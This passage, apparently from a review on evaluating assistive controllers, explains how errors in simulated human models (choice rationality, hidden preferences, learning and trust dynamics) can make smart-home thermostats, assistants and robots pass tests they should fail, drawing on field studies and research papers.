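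The researchers could have separated these causes by changing one part at a time. They could have simulated a resident with A's reward function and C's narrow band, another with the wide band and the relief term, and a third that differed from A only in metabolic rate. If the first resident had switched activities as often as C, the narrow band would have been enough to explain the switching. The worked example suggests that the narrow band might not be enough, but the example covers a single moment, and only simulations could show what happens over whole episodes.

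The results for resident D are of little help because the paper's text contradicts its table, which shows D spending more time on the settings and earning less reward with the smart home. That leaves C as the clearer of the two cases of harm, but C is also the resident with the strange metabolic rates.

The home's score also has a gap, because it falls when a resident changes the temperature but not when a resident gives up on an activity. C's extra work on the settings should lower the score, so testing on C would give some warning. But if another resident reacted to a stuffy room by switching back and forth between the television and the exercise mat without changing the temperature, the home would keep a perfect score.

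None of this undermines the main finding that a home can help one simulated resident and harm another, since one example is enough to show that, even an artificial one. The experiment doesn't show how common such residents are among real people, because none took part.

### How real households treat their thermostats

The best field evidence comes from a device simpler than the simulated home. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports randomised experiments with about 1,380 volunteer households in California. Half were offered a free smart thermostat, and the rest kept their old one. Households set a schedule for the new thermostat and could override it at the device or by phone. The thermostat learned how quickly the house warmed up and cooled down, but not what people liked.

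Engineering models had predicted that such devices would reduce electricity use by 1.3 per cent and gas use by 4.0 per cent. From 18 months of data from 2012 and 2013, the researchers estimated that electricity use fell by 0.09 per cent and gas use rose by 1.70 per cent, but they could not distinguish either change from zero. The standard error for gas implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a saving of about 2 per cent to an increase of almost 6, so the predicted saving of 4 per cent is unlikely. The electricity result is less conclusive, because its interval includes the predicted saving and extends to a saving of almost 4 per cent.

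Brandon and colleagues blame the human model behind the engineering predictions, which assumed that users program an efficient schedule and never depart from it. According to logs from 372 of the homes, people did program sensible schedules, usually on the day of installation, but then overrode them almost 1.7 times a day, typically with settings that used more energy. Households that scheduled efficient settings, as the models assume, saved 8 to 19 per cent of their gas. The researchers warn against treating this comparison as causal, since these households chose their own settings and may differ from the others in many ways.

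For gas, this looks like a false pass outside the laboratory. The predicted savings came from a human model with no override action, and the device then failed to deliver them. Energy companies subsidised such devices partly because of these predictions. Suman's residents are more realistic in that they can at least object to a setting.

### What a correction means, and what silence means

In Suman's simulated home, every correction counts as one unit of failure. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 541 studies of how residents deal with heating systems. In a real house, an override can mean that someone is cold, but it can also come from a disagreement between two people, an attempt to save money or confusion about what the automation is doing. A controller that raises the temperature after each upward correction would respond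 well when someone is cold, but perhaps badly in the other cases.

The absence of corrections is just as ambiguous. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues analysed records from 1,263 California households between 2017 and 2025. The largest group, 63 per cent, used only the three factory schedules (Home, Sleep and Away). Their settings did not drift over the years or detectably change even during the 2020 pandemic, when many people spent their days at home. This is consistent with people setting up the thermostat once and never returning to it.

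These people may have been comfortable, or they may have stopped bothering. The data don't show which, because they cover schedules, and a household that never edits its schedule can still override it for an evening. The households had also volunteered their data, and the researchers kept the devices with the longest and most complete records. A test that counts a lack of intervention as success would treat contented and resigned households alike. Korus-Du and colleagues cite research suggesting that relying heavily on automation can lead residents to avoid information and eventually abandon monitoring or maintenance.

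Even the chosen temperature is a poor guide to comfort. IBPSA-USA's *How can we make demand response programs more attractive to residential customers* explains that a household with a low winter setting may like cool rooms or may be trying to reduce its bill. A controller that lowers the heating further would suit the first kind of household better than the second. Korus-Du and colleagues also note that people manage heat by adjusting their clothing, using windows and moving to other rooms, whereas Suman's simulated residents can only change the temperature and humidity.

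### Timing and memory

People also take time to react. Sharma (2025), in the dissertation *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, analysed thermostat data from 1,400 single-occupant homes. Half of the responses to a setting change of 8 °F (about 4.4 °C) came within 15 minutes, and half of the responses to a change of 2 °F (about 1.1 °C) came within 30 minutes. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, based on 27,764 thermostats, reports the same times.

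Sharma attributes this to discomfort accumulating until the person acts. The figures don't fit the simplest version of this idea, a fixed limit on degrees multiplied by minutes, since 8 °F for 15 minutes makes 120 degree-minutes and 2 °F for 30 minutes makes only 60. But a house takes time to reach a new setting, so the occupants experienced smaller changes than these numbers suggest.

Suman's reward functions count discomfort as soon as the PMV leaves the band, regardless of how long it has lasted. PMV itself describes a steady state and has no term for time. If a controller repeatedly lets the room drift for five minutes and then restores it, C's reward function could register discomfort each time, while a real person might barely notice. If a controller keeps the room slightly too cold for hours but within the band, A's reward function would register no discomfort, even though the cold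 might gradually wear a person down.

*Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* examined about 5,000 US households in demand-response programmes, which adjust thermostats remotely when electricity demand is high. A household's earlier overrides and the number of earlier demand-response events both influenced whether it would override again. A simulated resident with no memory of these events would react to the twentieth the same way as to the first.

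### Residents built from thermostat records

A modeller can estimate how likely people are to override the controller instead of choosing a comfort band by hand. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulator for testing energy controllers on groups of buildings, simulates residents this way. Its developers grouped households by their preferred settings and fitted a separate model to each group. The models predict the probability of an override and the size of the change, and they distinguish between turning the temperature up and down.

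Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker (2024), in *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec*, used this approach to define two types of occupant, "Average" and "Tolerant". The simulation association IBPSA-USA describes a test with these types in *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response*. In each simulated household, a reinforcement-learning controller learned the occupant's preferences. Electricity use at peak times fell by 17 per cent, even though the occupants overrode about 21 per cent of the demand-response events.

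Such residents have a firmer basis than Suman's because their overrides come from records of real households. But the name "Tolerant" may be an overstatement. Kaspar and colleagues identified the types from temperature settings, and a household that keeps its rooms cool to save money might accept a cold room it chose but object to one a controller imposed. The models also predict what people do to the thermostat, not how they feel, so a developer would still need a separate way to judge comfort.

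Field trials could check these predictions, but there have been few. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) found 12 published residential trials of controllers that supervise heating or cooling equipment. They lasted between 3 and 182 days, and ten were in detached family homes. Even the longest was too short to cover a full year or to show whether residents would stop using a controller after several winters.

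Thermostat records would also miss the harm that Suman and colleagues found in resident C, because they show settings, temperatures and running times but not whether someone abandoned a film halfway through. Researchers have to ask residents about this. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) describes one method, in which researchers send very short surveys to residents' phones and link the answers to what the residents have just done in the home. The researchers want to know why people act as well as what they do, and they call the study a preliminary step towards general models of occupants.

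## Errors about what people want and how they choose

Thermostat records show which settings people chose. A model of a person also needs a reward function and a choice rule, the formula that turns the values of the options into the probability of choosing each. Suman's residents A and C had reward functions of different forms. Even a model with the right form can produce misleading test results if the modeller misjudges how reliably people choose what they prefer.

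### The Boltzmann choice rule

People don't always pick the option they value most. Most human models allow for this with the Boltzmann rule:

P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / Σ exp(β V(b))

Here V(a) is the value of option a, and the sum runs over all available options b. In a problem with many steps, Q-values replace V. β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. When β = 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1.

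With only two options, the probability of the better one depends on β and on the difference in value, d:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

People therefore make large mistakes less often than small ones. With β = 1, a person picks an option that is worse by 0.5 about 38 per cent of the time, and one that is worse by 3 only 5 per cent of the time.

De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, point out that reinforcement-learning developers use the same formula for artificial agents and call it a softmax policy. According to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a convenient value.

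### One behaviour, two verdicts

Suppose a person picks the warm setting over the cool one on 73 per cent of recorded evenings. The person could be Nora, who cares a lot about warmth but chooses erratically, or Tom, who cares little but chooses consistently. A new controller imposes the cool setting to save energy worth 0.5 on the same scale as the person's comfort. The last two rows show its effect on an evening when the person would otherwise have had the warm setting.

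| | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | 4 |
| Value of warm over cool | 1 | 0.25 |
| Probability of picking warm | 73% | 73% |
| Energy saved by the controller | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net effect of the controller | −0.5 | +0.25 |

The controller harms Nora and benefits Tom, although their recorded behaviour is the same. If the test simulates Tom but the real occupant is Nora, the evaluation gap is 0.75 and the controller passes when it should fail. Recording more evenings would make the 73 per cent figure more precise but would not distinguish Nora from Tom.

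This happens because the Boltzmann rule uses only the product of β and the values. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general result for problems with many steps, which is that assuming the wrong β amounts to rescaling the reward function. Rescaling is often harmless because it doesn't change which option a person prefers. It matters here because the developer weighs comfort against energy, and assuming a larger β shrinks the inferred value of comfort but not the value of energy.

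A different kind of choice would distinguish Nora from Tom. Suppose the energy company pays the occupant the full 0.5 for choosing the cool setting. Nora still prefers warm by 0.5 and picks it 62 per cent of the time. Tom now prefers cool by 0.25 and picks warm only 27 per cent of the time. A person who picks cool more than half the time values the payment more than the warmth, whatever β is. But this works only if the occupant notices the payment and gives it full weight, which is another assumption about how people choose.

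### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from biases

Nora and Tom both follow the Boltzmann rule, but the problem gets much worse if the modeller doesn't know what rule a person follows. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

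For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Consider someone who turns up the heating on cold evenings:

| Reading | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Warm evenings and low bills | Fairly well, with some lapses |
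| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores rewards |
| Literal | To perform exactly these actions | By taking the most rewarding action each time |
| Reversed | Cold evenings and high bills | By always doing the opposite of what would help |

All four readings predict the same behaviour but lead to different verdicts on a controller. If the person wants nothing, no controller can do harm, so every controller passes. If the person wants to perform exactly these actions, a controller that heats the room perfectly is harmful because it removes the need to use the dial.

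Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Adding a few instructions to a program for the person's behaviour produces the indifferent or the literal reading. The reversed reading is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds a minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner. The sensible reading, however, has to specify every bias and its strength, such as the influence of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay, which seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

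Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible reading is more complex, and they support this with examples rather than a proof. Their formal results also assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. Whether or not the conjecture is true, a developer, like anyone else, would reject the reversed reading because of what we already believe about people, not because of anything in the recordings. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They add that people often agree about each other's motives, so people must share some of these assumptions.

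### Assumptions, calibration and advice

The Boltzmann rule is one such assumption, and it contributes a lot of information. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares it with a weaker one, that the person is a no-regret learner, whose average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero over time. In general, such a person's behaviour reveals only the preferred action in each state, not how much better it is than the others. A Boltzmann chooser's behaviour also reveals the size of the difference, because the worse an option is to them, the less often they choose it. But a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the value of every option exactly, which people with limited time and memory don't.

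Ghosal and colleagues propose measuring β. They give the person a known goal, for example by telling them what each square of a grid is worth, and fit β to how well the person pursues it. In simulations, they fitted β to five responses for each of four known reward functions. When the simulated human was very erratic, the fitted β gave much better estimates of an unknown reward function than the default of 1, and about as good as those from the true β. Their user study also favoured fitting β. A developer who fits β this way for a thermostat still has to assume that people are as consistent at home in the evening as they are in the calibration task.

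The same researchers found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly picks an option that is worse by 1 point. Under the true reward function, that choice is 0.37 times as probable as the better one if β = 1, but only 0.018 times as probable if β = 4. With the higher value, the modeller is therefore likely to reject the true reward function in favour of one that explains the mistake as a preference. The researchers advise choosing a low β when in doubt.

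That advice is about learning rewards, and it doesn't always make a controller test safer. Assuming a low β makes preferences look strong, which protects Nora from a controller that takes warmth away. The same assumption can hide the harm to Tom from a controller that always imposes the warm setting and uses extra energy worth 0.5. This controller does him net harm of 0.25, but a model with β = 1 overstates his liking for warmth, so the test shows a net benefit of 0.5 and the controller passes. A developer who is unsure about β should run the test with both low and high values and see whether the verdict changes.

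Another approach is to collect several kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises six, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. An occupant could rate an evening, compare two evenings or correct the thermostat. Some kinds work better than others for a given person. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when someone acts very erratically. But the 2025 paper treats all six as choices based on the same reward function. If a habit or misunderstanding affects all of them, the feedback will be consistent but wrong about what the person wants.

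De Peuter and Kaski's assistant infers biases while it works with the person. In one of their tasks, a simulated traveller plans a day trip from 100 sights, and about half of the travellers refuse to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. The assistant suggests changes and uses the ones the traveller accepts or rejects to update its estimates of the traveller's tastes and this bias. After 11 interactions, it did better than versions that assumed every traveller had the bias or that none did. In a second task, managing a shop's stock, simulated managers earned an average reward of 185.5 with the assistant and 123.7 without it. An automated system that was given their true rewards earned 187.6.

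These results come from favourable conditions, because the simulated people followed the same kind of model that the assistant used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski say that they did not test what happens when that model is wrong. Even if it is wrong, though, their assistant only gives advice, which a person can ignore. If a thermostat mistakes Nora for Tom, suggesting the cool setting does her much less harm than imposing it.

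### When mistakes lean one way

Under the Boltzmann rule, people make random mistakes but still choose the better option more often than any other. If a bias leads most people to the worse option, no positive value of β can correct for it, because β changes only the size of the inferred difference between the options, not its sign. For example, if people prefer a wrong answer to the right one in three out of four comparisons, the rule implies that the wrong answer is better by ln 3 / β, which is about 1.1 with β = 1 and about 11 with β = 0.1.

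Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested this on language models. They generated comparisons from a collection of about 29,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, with the biased answer winning three times out of four. They trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to train a language model. The language model's accuracy fell from 42.4 per cent before this training to less than 2 per cent afterwards. Changing the fixed β to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 made almost no difference.

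The researchers then gave each comparison its own β. Another language model estimated the probability D that the preferred answer reflected a bias, and they set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls once D passes it. When three comparisons favour the wrong answer and one favours the right answer, the right answer comes out ahead if its comparison has more than three times the β of each of the others. With this method, the trained model answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly.

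The improvement depended on the judging model recognising the biases. For the 21 types of bias it detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types it detected with less than 55 per cent accuracy, the share rose by at most 1 point. The researchers also simulated the biased comparisons and used the known correct answers to choose k and t. Unlike a probability puzzle, a choice of bedroom temperature has no correct answer. If a judge treats sleeping at 15 °C as a mistake, a controller that overheats the bedroom will pass. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

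### How far errors in the model distort the reward

No human model is perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function. They also found that under certain conditions the error in the reward function stays in proportion to the error in the model.

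The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the error in the human model. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the person's actual probabilities and grows as they move further apart. If a person picks the warm setting 73 per cent of the time and the model predicts 80 per cent, the divergence is about 0.014.

In the worst-case example, a person who likes the cold sets a dial that runs continuously from 0 (cold) to 1 (hot). They behave almost exactly as the model predicts, except that a tiny region around the hottest setting attracts them far more than it should. The region is so narrow that they rarely land in it, so the divergence between the model and their behaviour is close to zero. But the hottest setting is still their single most likely choice. If the recordings happen to contain only that choice, the modeller concludes that the person loves heat.

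Hong and colleagues prove that even a tiny divergence between a person's behaviour and the model of it can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of recordings and any continuous range of actions, it is possible to construct a person for whom this error, measured as a squared distance, exceeds half of the largest possible error, however small the allowed divergence. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person would have to behave unusually at exactly the recorded actions, and the recordings would have to misrepresent what the person usually does.

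The reassuring result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, under both the real behaviour and the model. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

where c is larger when the curve bends more sharply. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.08, so the typical error is at most about 0.28. Because the bound applies to the squared error, a modeller has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the guaranteed error.

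The condition can fail in very simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The example of Nora and Tom also shows that a model can fit behaviour well even when the divergence in the bound is large. The bound uses the divergence between the person and a model that contains the person's true reward function. If the modeller assumes β = 4 and enters Nora's true value of 1, the model predicts that she will pick warm 98 per cent of the time, and the divergence is 0.51. But the modeller doesn't know her true value, and instead fits one that makes the model match her actual rate of 73 per cent exactly. The proof also assumes that the recordings identify a single reward function, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

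In the experiments, simulated people crossed grids with lava and a chance of slipping, or landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, some were short-sighted and some were still learning the game. In each case, a small divergence came with a small error in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a landing pad off to one side. They trained a policy to imitate these players, using all ten people's games together. They blended this policy with a near-optimal player in different proportions and used the blend as the human model. The more of the imitation policy the blend contained, the more accurately they could infer where the players were trying to land.

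This is encouraging, but the only unknown in the reward was a single number, the position of the pad. The blend also moved straight towards the right answer, whereas a modeller who adds a plausible bias may move away from it. And a small error in the reward function doesn't guarantee a good controller, because, as Hong and colleagues note, some environments turn small disagreements about rewards into large differences in performance.

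In a more recent test, *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which estimates players' rewards and their consistency together, omitted one of the five features that the players cared about from its model of their rewards. The estimates still improved with more data and predicted behaviour well, but they approached the best approximation possible with four features, not the players' true rewards. The test also compared only the direction of the reward weights, not their size, so a good result would not show whether the occupant is Nora or Tom.

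### Accurate predictions from the wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring rewards from behaviour), describe other ways to get a person's values wrong. A modeller may be mistaken about what the person can do or what they know. If a window is painted shut but the modeller assumes that it opens, the occupant will appear to like stuffy air. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a modeller who assumes they knew this will conclude that they wanted a walk.

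In their most detailed example, Alice has nine days to write a paper, relaxes for eight and writes it on the last. One model treats her as planning well apart from random mistakes. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally writes it, the model attributes her earlier behaviour to randomness, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. Another model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue what is immediate, and never assigns a high probability to her not caring. A scheduling assistant that relied on the first model would give her writing time to something else on day six, and a simulated Alice built on the same model would not object.

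The model that predicts a person's behaviour most accurately can still be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal but makes two small mistakes along the way is right on only 98. A developer who selects models by accuracy would choose the one with the wrong values, and a controller that gave the person boring tasks forever would pass a test against that model. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions that depend most on the person's goals, which here means the prediction for day 100.

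### When a theory of people beats a black box

If rewards are hard to infer, a developer could instead train a neural network to predict what people do. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared this black-box approach with a theory-based model. The theory-based model assumes that the human pursues a reward function, and developers fit the function's weights to recordings. In the paper's simulation, a robot car has to change lanes to avoid two trucks, and it does best by merging in front of a human driver, who will slow down to make room.

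At first, the human driver matched the theory exactly. The theory-based model succeeded even when it was trained only on data from people driving alone. It assumed that drivers want to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would make room. The black-box model's training data had no examples of drivers reacting to a merging car, so the robot waited and merged behind, and never collected the data that would have corrected the model. The black-box model caught up only when the researchers supplied examples of successful merges, and it needed about ten times as much data.

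The researchers then changed the driver so that the theory was wrong. Some drivers had blind spots, some planned only one step ahead, some panicked and one aggressively tried to stay in front. The theory-based model still did better at first, and the black-box model did not overtake it even with plenty of data. This was partly luck, because the theory-based model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down. The robot planned only a few steps ahead, and the wrong prediction led it to merge early, which happened to work out well over the whole drive. Swamy and colleagues expect that black-box models would usually do better in the end, given enough of the right data.

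A human model used for planning can therefore be wrong and still lead to good decisions, but the same model is less suitable for testing. If the simulated driver always makes room, any controller that cuts in will pass the test, including one that causes a crash with the aggressive driver. A black-box driver trained on people driving alone has the opposite fault, because it doesn't react to the controller at all. The study used only simulated drivers, so it cannot show which of these errors is more common on real roads.

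## Errors about how people learn and adapt

A reward function and a choice rule describe a person at one moment, but someone who lives with a controller for months may start to behave differently. Adaptation is a change in behaviour caused by experience while the reward function stays the same. Preference change, in which the reward function changes, is a separate problem. A modeller has to decide what the simulated human can learn and how quickly.

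### Three assumptions about learning

The simplest assumption is that the person learns nothing and has a fixed policy. A modeller can instead assume that the person learns about the task, or about the controller. Each choice leaves something out of the test:

| What the simulated human learns | Example | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Overrides one cold evening in five, every winter | People who give up on the controller, come to depend on it or get better at using it |
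| How the task works | Finds out how fast the room warms up, or which temperature suits them | People who lose trust in the controller or stop checking it |
| How the controller behaves | Finds out whether its advice is good | People who lose skill at the task, or who take longer to notice bad advice |

Real people probably learn about the task and the controller at the same time, and they may confuse the two. An occupant whose room is always cold might blame the boiler when the controller is at fault. A simulated human that learns only about the controller would never make that mistake.

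### How long people follow bad advice

The speed of learning also matters. Let V be a person's trust in a controller's advice, from 0 to 1. Each time the person follows a piece of advice, they update their trust:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is 1 if the advice was good and 0 if it was bad, and α is again the learning rate. This is the Q-learning update without the term for future rewards. The person follows advice as long as V is at least 0.5.

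Suppose V starts at 0.8 and all the advice is bad. Each piece the person follows multiplies V by 1 − α. A fast learner with α = 0.3 follows bad advice twice, because V falls to 0.56 and then to 0.39. A slow learner with α = 0.05 follows it 10 times, because V is still 0.504 after nine pieces and only drops below 0.5 after the tenth.

Suppose the person loses one point for each piece of bad advice they follow, and the developer tolerates a loss of up to three points. The controller passes a test with the fast learner, but the slow learner would lose ten points. All of the controller's advice is bad, and it passes only because the simulated human soon stops listening, a protection that the slow learner doesn't provide.

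The difference is larger if the controller mixes in some good advice. If it alternates between bad and good advice, starting with bad, the fast learner still follows only two pieces of bad advice, while the slow learner follows 31 before V drops below 0.5.

A fast learner can also make the test too strict. Suppose a good controller makes two mistakes in its first week. The fast learner stops following its advice and never finds out that the later advice is good, because V changes only after the learner follows advice. A test with this learner could reject a controller that would have served the slow learner well.

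### Good advice that makes things worse

Even correct advice can do harm if people follow only some of it. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example with two decisions. Going left at the start earns 0.5 points and ends the task. Going right leads to a second decision, where right earns 1 point and left loses 1. An inexperienced user goes left at the start, but would choose at random if they reached the second decision.

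The best plan is to go right twice, so the assistant suggests that. If the user accepts each suggestion with probability p, the expected score is

(1 − p)/2 + p²

With p = 0.8, this is 0.74, which is better than 0.5. With p = 0.3, it is 0.44, because the user sometimes accepts the first suggestion, then rejects the second and loses a point. The advice helps only if p is above 0.5.

In Dieckow and Murena's formal description, the probability of accepting advice, p, can depend on everything that has happened so far. If p equals the fast learner's trust in the trust example, it starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.39 after two disappointments. The same correct advice is then worth 0.46, less than no advice. A test that kept p at 0.8 would miss this change.

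The assistant that Dieckow and Murena built assumes that p, the probability that the user accepts a suggestion, doesn't change with the history of suggestions. It estimates p and the user's own habits from what the user does, and uses these estimates to plan its suggestions. In a simulated grid world, performance suffered most when an assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept. Dieckow and Murena let acceptance decline over time in only one experiment, in which the assistant could also stay silent and learned to save its suggestions for critical moments. They have not yet tested their work with people.

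### People who are still finding out what they like

A person may also be learning about their own preferences. Someone rearranging a desk, for example, may not know which layout suits them until they have tried a few. Their reward function is fixed, but they have to discover it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot could help such a person.

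A multi-armed bandit is a set of options with unknown average rewards. In each round of the assistive version, the person requests an option, and the robot provides either that option or a different one. The person then experiences the reward, but the robot observes only the requests.

If the person already knows what they like and makes only occasional mistakes, the robot can provide the option they have requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot will then make only a limited number of mistakes on average, however long it runs. The same robot can fail permanently if the person is still learning what they like. Suppose an occupant tries a cooler bedroom once, sleeps badly for some unrelated reason and goes back to requesting the usual warmer temperature. The robot concludes that the occupant likes a warm bedroom and provides one every night, so the occupant never finds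 out that they would sleep better in a cooler one.

The researchers simulated several kinds of learner choosing among four options for 50 rounds, with a reward of 0 or 1 each time. For each kind, they trained a robot to assist it, and then tested every robot with every learner. They also trained a robot on an informed person who knew the best option and usually chose it. The table shows how much total reward changed with the robot's help:

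| Simulated learner | Robot trained on the same learner | Robot trained on the informed person |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a reward, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
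| Explores almost optimally (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot trained on the model of an informed person raised that model's reward by 1.46. A developer who tested the robot only on that model would approve it, even though it would harm four of the five learners. The near-optimal learner lost reward even with the robot trained for it, which Chan and colleagues attribute to their approximate training method.

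A learner that repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one does poorly alone, because it abandons even the best option after a single bad result. But a robot can infer from the learner's next request exactly what reward the learner just received, and by using this information it can in theory do as well as the best possible learner. A person's performance alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a robot can help them.

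In another version, the robot could choose an option itself or let the person choose. Robots trained on learners first gave the person different options to experience, then watched what the person chose, and then provided the option the person seemed to prefer. A robot trained on the informed person skipped the first step. All of these learners were simple programs, and Chan and colleagues call the lack of realistic human behaviour a significant limitation.

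### Inferring how people learn

Chan's robots were either given the simulated person's learning rule or built to assume one. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, tried to infer the rule from behaviour. In their main example, a person steers a robot arm using an internal model of it, such as an estimate of how strongly it responds to a command. The person chooses commands that would work well if the estimate were right, with some random error, and revises the estimate after seeing the arm move.

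The researchers train a neural network to predict these revisions. They can't observe the estimates, so they look for the network that makes the person's recorded commands most probable. Each new estimate would normally require solving a new reinforcement-learning problem. The researchers avoid this by approximating the arm's motion with linear equations and the person's rewards with quadratic ones, which gives a formula for the best command. The robot then treats the person's estimate as part of the state and plans actions to change it.

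They first tried this on three kinds of simulated learner:

- A gradient learner shifts its estimate a little in the direction that makes the latest observation more probable.
- A threshold learner does the same but ignores small discrepancies.
- A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every possible value and updates them all.

Gradient and threshold learners had to control a spacecraft or a robot arm with a faulty motor. A robot that planned with the inferred learning rule corrected the learners' estimates faster than practice alone, and did about as well as a robot that knew the true rule. It usually stopped intervening once the estimate was good enough, but it had to keep intervening with the threshold learner on the robot arm because this learner didn't learn from small discrepancies.

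In another simulation, a person steered an object towards one of three trays without noticing that only one had room. A robot that assumed people don't learn never intervened strongly enough to change the person's mind, and eventually just carried out the person's commands. A robot that planned for learning intervened more at the start and had to help less later.

In the user study, 12 people were recorded learning to steer a real robot arm, and another 10 tested the teaching robot. With teaching, each of the 10 steered an arm that pulled to the side, and without it, one that pulled in a different direction. The teaching robot exaggerated the pull at first so that people would notice it sooner. People's commands were significantly closer to optimal with teaching (p = 0.001).

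This shows that a robot can use a model of learning to improve what people do, but it is weaker evidence that they learned faster. Faster learning should make the benefit grow during the session, but the evidence for a change between the first and second halves was only marginal (p = 0.098). The participants also noticed no improvement in their performance or understanding of the arm. Tian and colleagues suggest that a minute or so per attempt may have been too short. A developer who relied on a questionnaire would have missed the effect, and might also miss a harmful one.

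A network trained like this could also serve as a simulated human in a test. But it represents an average learner, and errors in other parts of the model can distort what it learns. If the choice rule wrongly assumes that people are not short-sighted, the network will adjust the learning rule to compensate. The researchers warn that a robot might then influence people in unintended ways.

### Experiments with adaptive machines

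In Tian's model, the person learns about the arm but ignores the robot's actions when planning. Experiments suggest that people can learn how a machine reacts to them, even when they can't see its actions. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, asked people to move a mouse or a finger to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's position, h, and on a hidden action, m, which a machine set to minimise its own cost function.

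A simplified version shows how the outcome depends on what the person has learned. Suppose the person chooses h, the machine chooses m, and the person's cost is (h − 1)² + m². The machine does best by copying the person, so that m = h. A person who treats m as given will choose h = 1. The machine copies this, and the person's cost is 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own action alone. A person who has learned that the machine copies them will instead minimise (h − 1)² + h² by choosing h = 0.5, which reduces their cost to 0.5. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one side leads and the other responds.

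In the first experiment, 20 people faced machines that adapted at seven different speeds. People settled near the game's Nash equilibrium with the slowest machine and near the Stackelberg equilibrium, which was better for them, with the fastest. Chasnov and colleagues point out that this would not have happened if people had adapted by gradient descent, always moving in the direction that lowers their own cost given the machine's current action. In the simplified version, such a person ends up at h = 1 however fast the machine adapts. A developer who simulated people this way would underestimate how well they do with a fast machine.

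In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the same shift in crowd workers, with 30 people playing each version of the game. They also tried a display that showed the costs of nearby positions, calculated for the machine's current action. This moved people back towards the Nash equilibrium, possibly because it drew their attention to what would happen if the machine's action stayed the same. A learning rule fitted to people using one display may therefore be wrong for people using another.

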